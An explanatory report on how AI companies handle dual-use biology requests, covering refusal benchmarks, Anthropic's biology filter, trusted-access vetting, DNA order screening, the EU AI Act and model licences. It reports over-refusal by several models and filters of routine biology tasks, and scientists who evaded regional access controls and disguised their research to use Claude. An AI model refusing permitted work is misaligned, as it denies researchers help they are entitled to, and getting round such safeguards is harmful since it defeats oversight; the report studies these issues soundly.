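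The researchers tested 20 models and scored them by multiplying safety by helpfulness. OpenAI does much the same in training, but here safety was either 0 or 1. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the average for all models was 0.42. A perfect model would not reach 1, because there is often little a model can safely do for a malicious request. But the average was only 0.48 on the dual-use prompts, where models could safely do more.

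| Response to a dual-use prompt | Share of responses | Share of these judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General information on the original subject | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

General answers were therefore unsafe about as often as direct ones. Models may choose general answers for the riskier prompts, so this does not show that removing detail makes an answer more dangerous. But a general answer can still reveal a weak point. From an overview of how cars are stolen, a thief might learn which kind of lock to look for, while advice on protecting a car answers a related question with less risk. OpenAI's method can also reward that kind of redirection, so the finding counts against vague answers more than against safe-completion as a whole.

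Small changes in wording still affected whether models answered safely. Across the five wordings of each dual-use prompt, models gave only safe answers in 53 per cent of cases, only unsafe ones in 21 per cent, and a mix of the two in 25 per cent. OpenAI had found the same weakness in o3.

Uppaal and colleagues also asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate for the dual-use prompts that had produced unsafe answers. Some models missed the risk and recommended an unrestricted answer. GPT-5.4 more often recognised that it should limit its answer or refuse, although it had done neither when it answered the prompt. Better recognition of risky questions would do little to prevent unsafe answers in such cases.

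The results depend on automated graders, which were least reliable on the hardest cases, the dual-use prompts. On these, the grader's harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while a typical human reviewer differed from the other reviewers by 0.56. An AI model also wrote the prompts, so the intent labels describe the prompts' wording rather than a real person's plans.

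### Telling dangerous proteins from harmless ones

A biologist who designs a protein usually has to name the target it should attach to. That target is evidence about the project, and some models use it much better than others. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. One version names an ordinary human protein, another names a protein from a more worrying organism, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version names a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The researchers gave all 141 prompts to 19 models five times each.

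Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 per cent for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. But the overall rate is a poor measure of how well a model chooses what to refuse. Youden's J, the refusal rate for dangerous targets minus the rate for harmless ones, is more informative. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous target and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often.

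| Model | Refused, human protein | Refused, dual-use protein | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

Kimi refused the most and barely distinguished between targets. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless tasks as Opus 4.5, but it could not refuse more dual-use tasks because Opus 4.5 already refused them all.

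Refusals also depended on the type of task. Even when the target was an ordinary human protein, Anthropic's models refused 84 per cent of requests to design an enzyme but only 10 per cent of requests to predict a protein's structure. Nearly all of the models' refusals cited Anthropic's safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this looks like a filter with a few standard replies, rather than a model reasoning about each case.

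A high Youden's J shows that a model responds to how dangerous the target is, but not that it can identify why someone is asking. Many of the dual-use tasks are also plausible medical research, because a protein that attaches to a toxin could become an antidote. The researchers acknowledge that only independent experts could say which refusals of the riskier tasks were justified. They also prepared 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim and no medical or defensive justification. Eight models refused these at least 95 per cent of the time, while three refused about 1 per cent.

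Unverified claims about a user's profession or aim can also change a model's answer. When Weidener and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the user was a qualified researcher, it refused more of the harmless tasks.

### How often models refuse legitimate biologists

Other tests give different results on how common over-refusal is, meaning the refusal of requests that a model should answer. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological disasters, found little over-refusal when it tested 52 models with 542 prompts, all written by specialists with doctorates (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026, *BioTIER*). SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sets out who should get an answer to each kind of prompt.

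| Kind of prompt | Number | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Information that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Nobody, apart from a few people who test safeguards |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers, but not the general public |
| Ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to a dangerous subject | 144 | Everyone |

Refusal rates on the 398 prompts that models should refuse for the public ranged from 5.6 per cent to 96.4 per cent, the latter by Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, reports that a refusal rate of 64.6 per cent ranked second among 13 models. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent, but most of the questions it wrongly refused were close to a dangerous subject.

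*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), from LatchBio, a software company for biologists, and its partner American Wetware, found a very different result. It tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. The 16 combinations of a model and the software through which it uses tools refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks, and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

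Most of these refusals came from filters that the AI companies run separately from the model and that act before the model has examined the task. GPT-5.5 itself refused only 4 per cent of the routine tasks, but OpenAI's filter blocked another 40 per cent. One routine task was to design molecules that attach to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenom, but the word "toxin" may be enough to trigger a filter.

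Models refused the wrong tasks partly because of how the test was designed. The routine tasks contain a lot of alarming vocabulary, while the test's writers kept the most obvious alarming words out of the hazardous ones. The results therefore show that filters react to surface wording, but the refusal rates are not a good estimate of how often models refuse biologists' questions in general. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok spotted about 15 to 20 per cent of the hazards instead of 13 per cent. The higher figure is uncertain because the filters blocked so many tasks that few were left for the agents to judge.

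Results for GPT-5.5 show how far the three biology tests diverge.

| Test | What it treats as harmless or routine | Share that GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | Designing proteins for ordinary human targets | 58% |
| BioTIER | General biology questions, some near a dangerous subject | About 2% or less |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Analyses based on published research | About 44% |

Part of the disagreement is about what a model should refuse. SecureBio thinks the public should not get help with dual-use research, so BioTIER counts it as a success when a model refuses an unverified virologist's question about such work. Wintermute and colleagues include some research of this kind among their routine tasks. They say these tasks are not perfectly safe and that each developer has to decide how strict to be.

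This cannot be the whole explanation, because SecureBio would presumably also want models to help with ordinary human proteins. The kind of help matters too. Many of BioTIER's harmless prompts are requests for an explanation, while the other two tests involve practical work such as designing a protein or analysing data. A model may therefore answer a student who wants to know what an enzyme does but refuse a drug researcher who wants to design one.

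Agents also have more chances to fail, since a refusal at any step can stop the whole task. If an agent had an independent 5 per cent chance of a refusal at each of ten steps, the chance of at least one refusal would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

This fits a complaint by Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, quoted in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, that using leading AI models for bioengineering in May 2026 was a daily frustration.

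Some differences are still hard to explain. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything in RefusalBench, but fewer than 30 per cent of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. The tests used different prompts and settings, and may have accessed the model in different ways. Companies also change their safeguards without releasing a new model. SecureBio tested four models again in July 2026, weeks after the original tests.

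| Model | BioTIER prompts correctly refused, first test | July test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini's score rose after Google added a separate filter, and the model still answered nearly all the harmless questions. So stricter safeguards do not always block harmless work more often. But a biologist who plans a project around a model cannot rely on it to answer the same questions a month later.

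### Blocking almost all of biology

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, regardless of who asked or why. This was an act-based rule that depended on the question's topic. When the company released Claude Opus 4 the year before, it used safeguards that it described as "narrowly focused" on certain dangerous tasks (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the change. Fable 5 could outperform experts at some very complex biological tasks, and the company's tests suggested that it could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic did not think it could reliably distinguish such people from medical researchers, whose work can also involve dangerous pathogens and toxins. Scientists making a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood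 pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers know about this overlap and can present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad filter so that people with no interest in biology could use it immediately. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

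The filter is a classifier that checks both requests and answers. When it detects a restricted subject, it passes the request to Claude Opus 5, a model with less knowledge of biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The user still gets an answer, so a false positive does less harm than it would if the filter refused the request. This makes it more reasonable to accept many false positives, which are unavoidable when almost everyone who asks about biology is harmless.

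At launch, the classifier caught even everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what it should catch, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained it. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that the new version had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests. Most of the original fallbacks had therefore been for requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer once it had a better classifier.

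That figure counts fallbacks, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions. It also deliberately kept a safety margin, so the classifier still catches borderline questions that are probably harmless.

The August update helped patients, students and doctors much more than research biologists. Fable 5 still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their work. The better classifier marked the boundary of the topic more precisely, but it could not separate good purposes from bad ones within it. Anthropic plans to give researchers access by vetting them instead.

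### When a company can investigate

A company can learn more about a user's purpose by looking beyond a single question. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. In one case from May, a scientist asked for help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

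Anthropic still could not tell what the scientists were trying to do. It withheld their names partly for this reason, and Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company as saying "We do not assert that they intended harm". Anthropic had firmer evidence about their conduct. The New York Times reports that they evaded controls on access from blocked regions and tried to disguise the purpose of their research. Evading the controls presumably gave Anthropic grounds to ban the accounts whatever the research was for.

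## Does checking who the user is solve the problem?

The scientists whom Anthropic banned had hidden both their location and the purpose of their research. An AI company can avoid some of this guesswork by requiring people to identify themselves before giving them detailed help with biology. In a trusted access programme, the company gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. It usually checks a person or an institution, records a stated project and monitors what the user does afterwards. Such a rule is mainly entity-based, although recording the project makes it partly purpose-based.

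### The access-controls proposal

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts from the problem that users can invent any context they give in a chat. An identity document or a biosafety certificate is harder to fake, so Wybitul proposes a system that asks for one when an answer touches on sensitive knowledge. It would work roughly like this:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
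2. The company decides what proof a user needs for each category.
3. While the model writes an answer, the system checks whether the answer falls into one of the categories.
4. If it does and the user lacks the proof, the system refuses and tells the user what proof to get. If the system is unsure about the category, it can keep fuller logs and send the answer for a safety review before the user sees it.

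In Wybitul's example, anyone could ask about basic biology. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, would require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user and is useful mainly because it deters some people and leaves a trail for investigators.

Checking who a user is does not establish why they are asking. A biosafety certificate, for example, is only a proxy for good intentions. It shows that its holder knows how to handle a pathogen, and a scientist in a weapons programme may well have one.

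Sorting the knowledge is also difficult. Existing lists mostly name whole organisms or compounds, so experts would have to break work with a pathogen into pieces of knowledge and judge how often each piece is used to cause harm. Wybitul is somewhat encouraged by the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list precursors as well as finished agents, but accepts that some knowledge may be necessary for both harmless and harmful work.

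A company could enforce the categories by training a separate model for each level of access, but it might then have to maintain dozens of models. It could instead use a filter, but filters are sometimes less capable than the models they monitor, and attackers can exploit that gap. Wybitul proposed storing restricted knowledge in separate modules of a single model. Someone who stopped a module from activating to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge inside it. This method was entirely theoretical when Wybitul proposed it.

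Wybitul argues that if a company asks for proof only where it now refuses, honest users may gain access but can't lose any. Safety might still suffer, because someone with a forged certificate could get an answer that the company now refuses to give. Wybitul replies that companies can make the checks strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries, a plausible but untested claim.

Companies could also require proof of who the user is for questions that models now answer. This would make it harder to split a dangerous request into several harmless-looking ones, but would inconvenience honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a check on every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. The burden would fall mostly on users such as virologists, who would lose most of the model's usefulness if they couldn't get the required proof.

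### The example of banks

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) similarly argues that current systems cannot reliably identify dangerous biological outputs, so a company should also ask whether it trusts the user. It bases this approach on anti-money-laundering law, under which banks verify their customers' identities and watch their accounts for unusual behaviour.

The record of those laws is not very encouraging. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. The checks probably deter some criminals, and they give investigators records after a crime, but those records are less useful if the crime is the release of a contagious virus.

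### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up programmes like this. An organisation that wants to use OpenAI's ordinary models for biology can fill in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a form with contract terms attached. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes less restricted access for select institutions. Anthropic introduced its Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026. According to press reports, users must renew its standard authorisation every year and its high-risk authorisation, which covers a single project, every six months.

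| Programme | What the company considers | What rests largely on the applicant's word | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, trusted access | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, and whether the research fits the institution's mission | Details of the project, channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders | The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access |
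| OpenAI, special access | Biosafety and security controls, intended use | What the answers are really for | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects, with continued monitoring |
| Anthropic, life sciences | The person or organisation, and the project for high-risk work | What the project is really for | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default, and the authorisation expires |

OpenAI compares the project with the institution's mission, which would catch the front company from the first example if it had no laboratory or publications. But the uses OpenAI may approve range from vaccine development to teaching and "life-sciences diligence" (presumably investors examining a biotech company), so the general list excludes little. A customer's own application is more restrictive, because the customer may use the programme only for the activities it described there. OpenAI can treat a false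 statement in the application as a breach of contract without proving that anyone planned a weapon.

Special access still has an act-based limit, because OpenAI blocks answers associated with weaponisation for every user. The institution's status affects only how much detail the model gives about subjects that fall between harmless topics and weaponisation.

OpenAI reserves GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research, for vetted users. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces that the company is extending access to developers of defensive tools and to selected government partners in the United States and allied countries. The first users include the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use the model for, among other things,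 characterising emerging biological threats. A request for help with such work would look alarming from an anonymous account, but OpenAI accepts it from the laboratory because it has vetted the user.

Anthropic took longer to let biologists use its strongest models. In August 2026, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in *Expanding our support for scientists*, but still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models. In early September, *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the first participants in the new programme had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards that allow professional research in the life sciences. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. By November, life scientists could apply to use its successor, according to *Claude Mythos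 5.2*.

An authorisation for a single project makes monitoring easier. If a team has approval to work on a dengue vaccine and starts asking about anthrax, a reviewer can see the mismatch without guessing at anyone's motives. The six-month limit also helps when a project changes hands or direction. Neither helps much if the project description is as broad as "pandemic preparedness".

Anthropic has a parallel programme for cybersecurity. In October, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divided it into three levels of access. According to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, applicants give details of themselves and their organisation for verification, describe their work, and attest that they have the security controls required for the level they want. Like OpenAI, Anthropic can verify who applicants are more easily than it can verify that they have those controls.

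### Whom the checks would stop

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two 5.1 models judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Vetting suits this threat quite well, because someone with only a basic background is unlikely to have a laboratory, a record of publications and an employer who will sign a contract.

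The misuse Anthropic has described looks different. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company's September 2026 report contained five case studies of dual-use biological research. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that the cases included possible gain-of-function research, which involves experiments that give a pathogen new abilities. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* adds that one researcher in an unsupported region used an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

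An identity check would probably have stopped the automatically generated account. The platform is a harder case, because a company that vets it still does not know who the platform's users are. A working virologist could prove that he or she is a scientist, and would fail the check only on nationality or location, if at all.

A state weapons programme could write a particularly good application for access. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, could have shown a reviewer real institutes, qualified staff and real vaccine projects. Giving access only to American organisations would exclude a similar programme abroad, but it would also exclude every legitimate vaccine institute outside the United States.

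### How DNA companies check orders

Companies that make DNA to order were checking both products and customers long before AI companies did. Before making a genetic sequence, a careful company compares it with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and confirms who the customer is. If the sequence matches something dangerous, the company asks for more, such as evidence of a legitimate use. Most customers order harmless sequences, so they are never asked for this. Wybitul's system would treat an AI model's answers in much the same way.

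Screening has been largely voluntary. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA from companies that attested to screening both orders and customers. The framework applied at first to sequences of at least 200 letters, and the minimum was due to fall to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline and had not published a replacement by early 2026. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have proposed a law that would require the DNA companies themselves to screen, even when the customer has no federal funding.

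The British government's guidance, issued in October 2024, is also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers to screen orders and to check that buyers of risky products have a legitimate need for them.

Companies have not always screened orders effectively, even after promising to. In an FBI-approved test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. The fragments could not cause an infection by themselves. The researchers reported in 2024 that 36 of the companies had supplied them, including members of an industry group that had committed to screening.

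This is poor evidence against combining the two checks, since a company that did both properly should have stopped and asked questions. It is better evidence against relying on companies' attestations, as the 2024 framework largely did. A regulator can instead check compliance itself by placing test orders without warning.

DNA companies also have an easier task than AI companies in some respects. They need a delivery address, and they can examine each order before they ship it. An AI company may vet a user once and then answer thousands of questions, and it can't take back its answers.

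### Insiders and stolen accounts

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed every check in the table, because Ivins had a real identity, a post at a respected institution, biosafety training and an approved project on anthrax vaccines.

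People with bad intentions may also take over a vetted user's account. Suppose a programme has 50,000 users, and 1 in 100,000 people means harm, as in the earlier example. The expected number of malicious insiders is

50,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.5.

If thieves take over 1 account in 1,000 each year, they get 50 accounts. Most of the thieves probably want free computing or company secrets, but if 1 in 100 wants help with a weapon, that is another 0.5 people, so stolen accounts add as much risk as insiders. Based on these invented figures, login security seems to deserve about as much attention as the application form.

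OpenAI's terms deal with both risks. Under them, the company asks institutions about background checks, regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. An institution that really does these things has a fair chance of noticing a rogue employee, because colleagues know much more about a project than an AI company does.

Monitoring can catch some of what vetting misses, but customers object to it. A drug company, for example, may not want anyone else to store its questions about an unpatented molecule. Anthropic is therefore introducing a system that runs automated monitoring on data customers keep on their own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic says that if a person has to review something, the customer does it by default. This should work against a rogue employee, but much less well against a rogue institution, which would be reviewing itself.

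Wybitul also raises a privacy problem, since the system links users' real names to their questions. A list of which scientists are asking about which pathogens would interest foreign intelligence services, and perhaps also people looking for accounts to steal.

### Who counts as a scientist

A large university can easily meet OpenAI's conditions because it already has lawyers, a misconduct office and somebody responsible for security. A four-person laboratory may have none of these, and may hesitate to sign a contract that makes it pay for damage to third parties if someone misuses its access. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme has a separate route for independent researchers, but they can get only one kind of access, for defensive work.

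Researchers in poorer countries face additional obstacles. Wybitul notes that some live in places where the required certificates do not exist, and suggests that companies work with regional authorities and review these applicants individually in the meantime. This would help, but individual reviews cost money, and a small laboratory brings in little revenue. Banks have often closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking these customers cost more than the banks earned from them. However, OpenAI's biodefence programme accepts applications from all over the world, and a vaccine that CEPI develops with the programme's help could benefit countries whose own scientists have no access.

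It is also unclear whether the company or a public authority should decide who gets access. OpenAI can suspend a customer "in its sole discretion", and its terms mention no appeal. A researcher whose competitor has access might lose a year's lead because of a decision that nobody has to explain. But the company knows what its model can do and can act within minutes, while a public authority might take months.

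A government could certify the scientists instead and leave the companies to check the certificates. The United States already does something similar for people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Their institutions must register, and the FBI checks each person against criminal and other records. AI companies could accept that clearance as proof, as Wybitul suggests for high-risk knowledge. But the clearance is for people who handle the physical material, so many computational biologists do not have it. Government involvement can also narrow access, at least for a time. After the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 with the government's approval for a set of American organisations.

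### What the companies have published

OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements don't include the number of biologists who applied, the number turned away, or the reasons for turning them away. OpenAI has named some of its partners. Anthropic has disclosed a little more about cybersecurity, where it extended one programme to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The New York Times reports that the company withheld the countries and the specific biological agents involved. The life sciences programme was only just admitting its first participants at the end of that period, so the five biology cases provide almost no evidence of how vetted users behave.

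Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the vetting is strict, lax or just slow. It would help if companies published annual totals of applications, refusals and suspensions by country and type of institution. The FBI's published search figures showed the effect of its reforms without identifying anyone it had searched for. A company could also let outside testers apply on behalf of invented laboratories, as Edison and colleagues did when they placed test orders for DNA. If most of these applications were approved, the company would learn this before a real front company discovered it.

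### When users can go elsewhere

Vetting only works on people who need a company's permission to use its model. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which refused almost none of the protein-design tasks in RefusalBench, and run it without identifying themselves. But it is older and far less capable than the restricted Mythos 5.1, which a weapons maker would still prefer. The benefit of vetting depends on that difference in capability. If a model of similar ability to Mythos 5.1 becomes free to download a year later, vetting will have delayed attackers by up to a year. Vaccine developers can use that time, as can companies such as Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is testing GPT-Rosalind for screening DNA orders.

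## Does controlling a model's release control what it is used for?

A developer decides when to release a model and in what form. It can run the model on its own servers, install it on a customer's network, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can easily see when a model is released, so lawmakers, developers and officials have all tried to use release to set conditions on what the model may be used for. Whether those conditions can be enforced depends largely on who can monitor the model's use afterwards.

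### Two tracks in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from forbidden uses such as social scoring to uses with no specific duties. A system's level depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use that its provider (usually the company that puts it on the market) gives in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. For example, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while software that ranks film reviews is not, even if the two share most of their code. The provider declares the purpose, but a regulator can check it by comparing the manual with the sales brochure. Providers of high-risk systems must also plan for misuse that they can reasonably foresee.

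ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and it did not fit this scheme. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that general-purpose AI is by definition not limited to a purpose that would place it in a risk category. In December 2023, the negotiators agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Act defines by their "significant generality" and the wide range of tasks they can perform. Developers of these models generally have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, whatever their customers do with the models. Developers of models above the compute threshold have further duties.

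The first track also covers users who change a system's purpose. Suppose the online retailer buys a chatbot to answer customers, and its personnel department starts using it to shortlist job applicants. This new use makes the chatbot a high-risk system, and the retailer takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must normally help by providing technical information. It is exempt if it clearly told customers not to turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, even though that instruction may not prevent them from doing so.

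The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The retailer's 5,000 chips would need more than two months for that at a realistic speed, so almost no ordinary modification passes this threshold, however much it changes what the model is good for.

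### Exemptions for research and armies

The Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The pre-market exemption ends with an observable act, the product's release. The scientific research exemption is harder to apply to downloadable weights. A laboratory that publishes a model of virus evolution "for research only" could argue that the exemption still applies, although it cannot know how people who download the model will use it.

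The EU AI Act also exempts systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It sets no limits on what an army may do with a commercial model. But if a defence ministry lends its image-recognition system to the police, the police must comply with the Act, and so must a company that sells one system to both soldiers and hospitals.

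The two tracks have also moved at different speeds. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duties on high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards were not ready.

| Duties | What they depend on | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Mostly the use | February 2025 |
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary | Whether the model is general-purpose | August 2025 for new models; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
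| Telling people that they are talking to a machine | How the system deals with people | August 2026 |
| Testing, records and human oversight for high-risk systems | Mostly the intended purpose | Moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

In December 2026, developers of general-purpose models already had duties that apply regardless of purpose, while most duties based on intended purpose would not take effect for at least another year.

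### Licences that forbid certain uses

A developer that publishes weights can also set its own limits in the licence. The research project BigScience released the language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that forbade using it for medical advice or for predicting who will commit a crime. Meta's policy for its Llama models bans military uses, espionage and weapons development, among other things. Meta also has some entity-based terms. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and Meta did not license the Llama 4 models, which process images as well as text, to companies based in the EU.

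Such a licence can bind users both as a contract, if they accept it, and as a copyright permission, so someone who breaks its conditions may be infringing copyright. In 2008 a US appeals court accepted the copyright argument in a dispute over free software for model railways. These licences usually require users to impose the same limits on anyone they pass the model to.

Contract and copyright both have gaps as ways to enforce a model's license terms. A contract does not bind someone who gets the weights from a person who left out the terms. Copyright could apply to that recipient, but it protects human authorship, and the training process, rather than a person, sets a model's weights. No court appears to have decided whether weights qualify for copyright protection.

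Wording about purpose can also worry cautious users more than malicious ones. The programmer Douglas Crockford once released software on condition that people use it for good, not evil. By his account, a large company's lawyers asked for an exception because they could not be sure what its customers would do, and he gave the company permission to use it for evil. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, accepts no limits on fields of use and gives genetic research as an example of a field that a licence may not exclude. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, have moved to standard software licences that do not list forbidden uses.

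There is no public record of a developer suing anyone over a forbidden use of downloadable weights. In the best-known apparent breach, reported by Reuters in November 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a tool meant for military intelligence and decision-making. Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had little prospect of enforcing that policy against a foreign army. The project became known because the researchers had published a paper about it.

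Adapting the model was probably cheap. The researchers used about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record had 500 tokens, one pass through them would take

6 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁸ calculations.

A single H100 could do this training in about three hours. Meta had trained the original model on 2 trillion tokens, 40,000 times as many as this project used. Any compute threshold low enough to cover such a project would also cover a great many student projects. A Meta executive doubted that so little data could have added much, so ChatBIT is better evidence that the licence did not control how the model was used than that the Chinese army gained an important capability.

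Days after the report, Meta announced that it would allow American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Whether its ban on military use applied now depended partly on which country's military was using the model.

Meta had already tried limiting who could download its weights. In February 2023, it offered the first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, for non-commercial work. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down some copies and a download tool, but the weights kept circulating.

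### Anthropic's two excluded uses

Purpose limits should be easier to enforce against a single known customer with a signed contract. Anthropic had such a customer in the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

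In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

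A use could be lawful and still break Anthropic's terms. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a US senator that it bought location data from phones, including phones in the United States, and did not believe it needed a warrant. Using a model to combine such data on millions of people might be legal, but most people would call it mass surveillance. The Department's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban such weapons.

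The Department argued mainly that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military operates. A Pentagon official said the military issues only lawful orders, according to JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception. A commander would understandably not want to depend on a phone call to a supplier in the middle of an operation.

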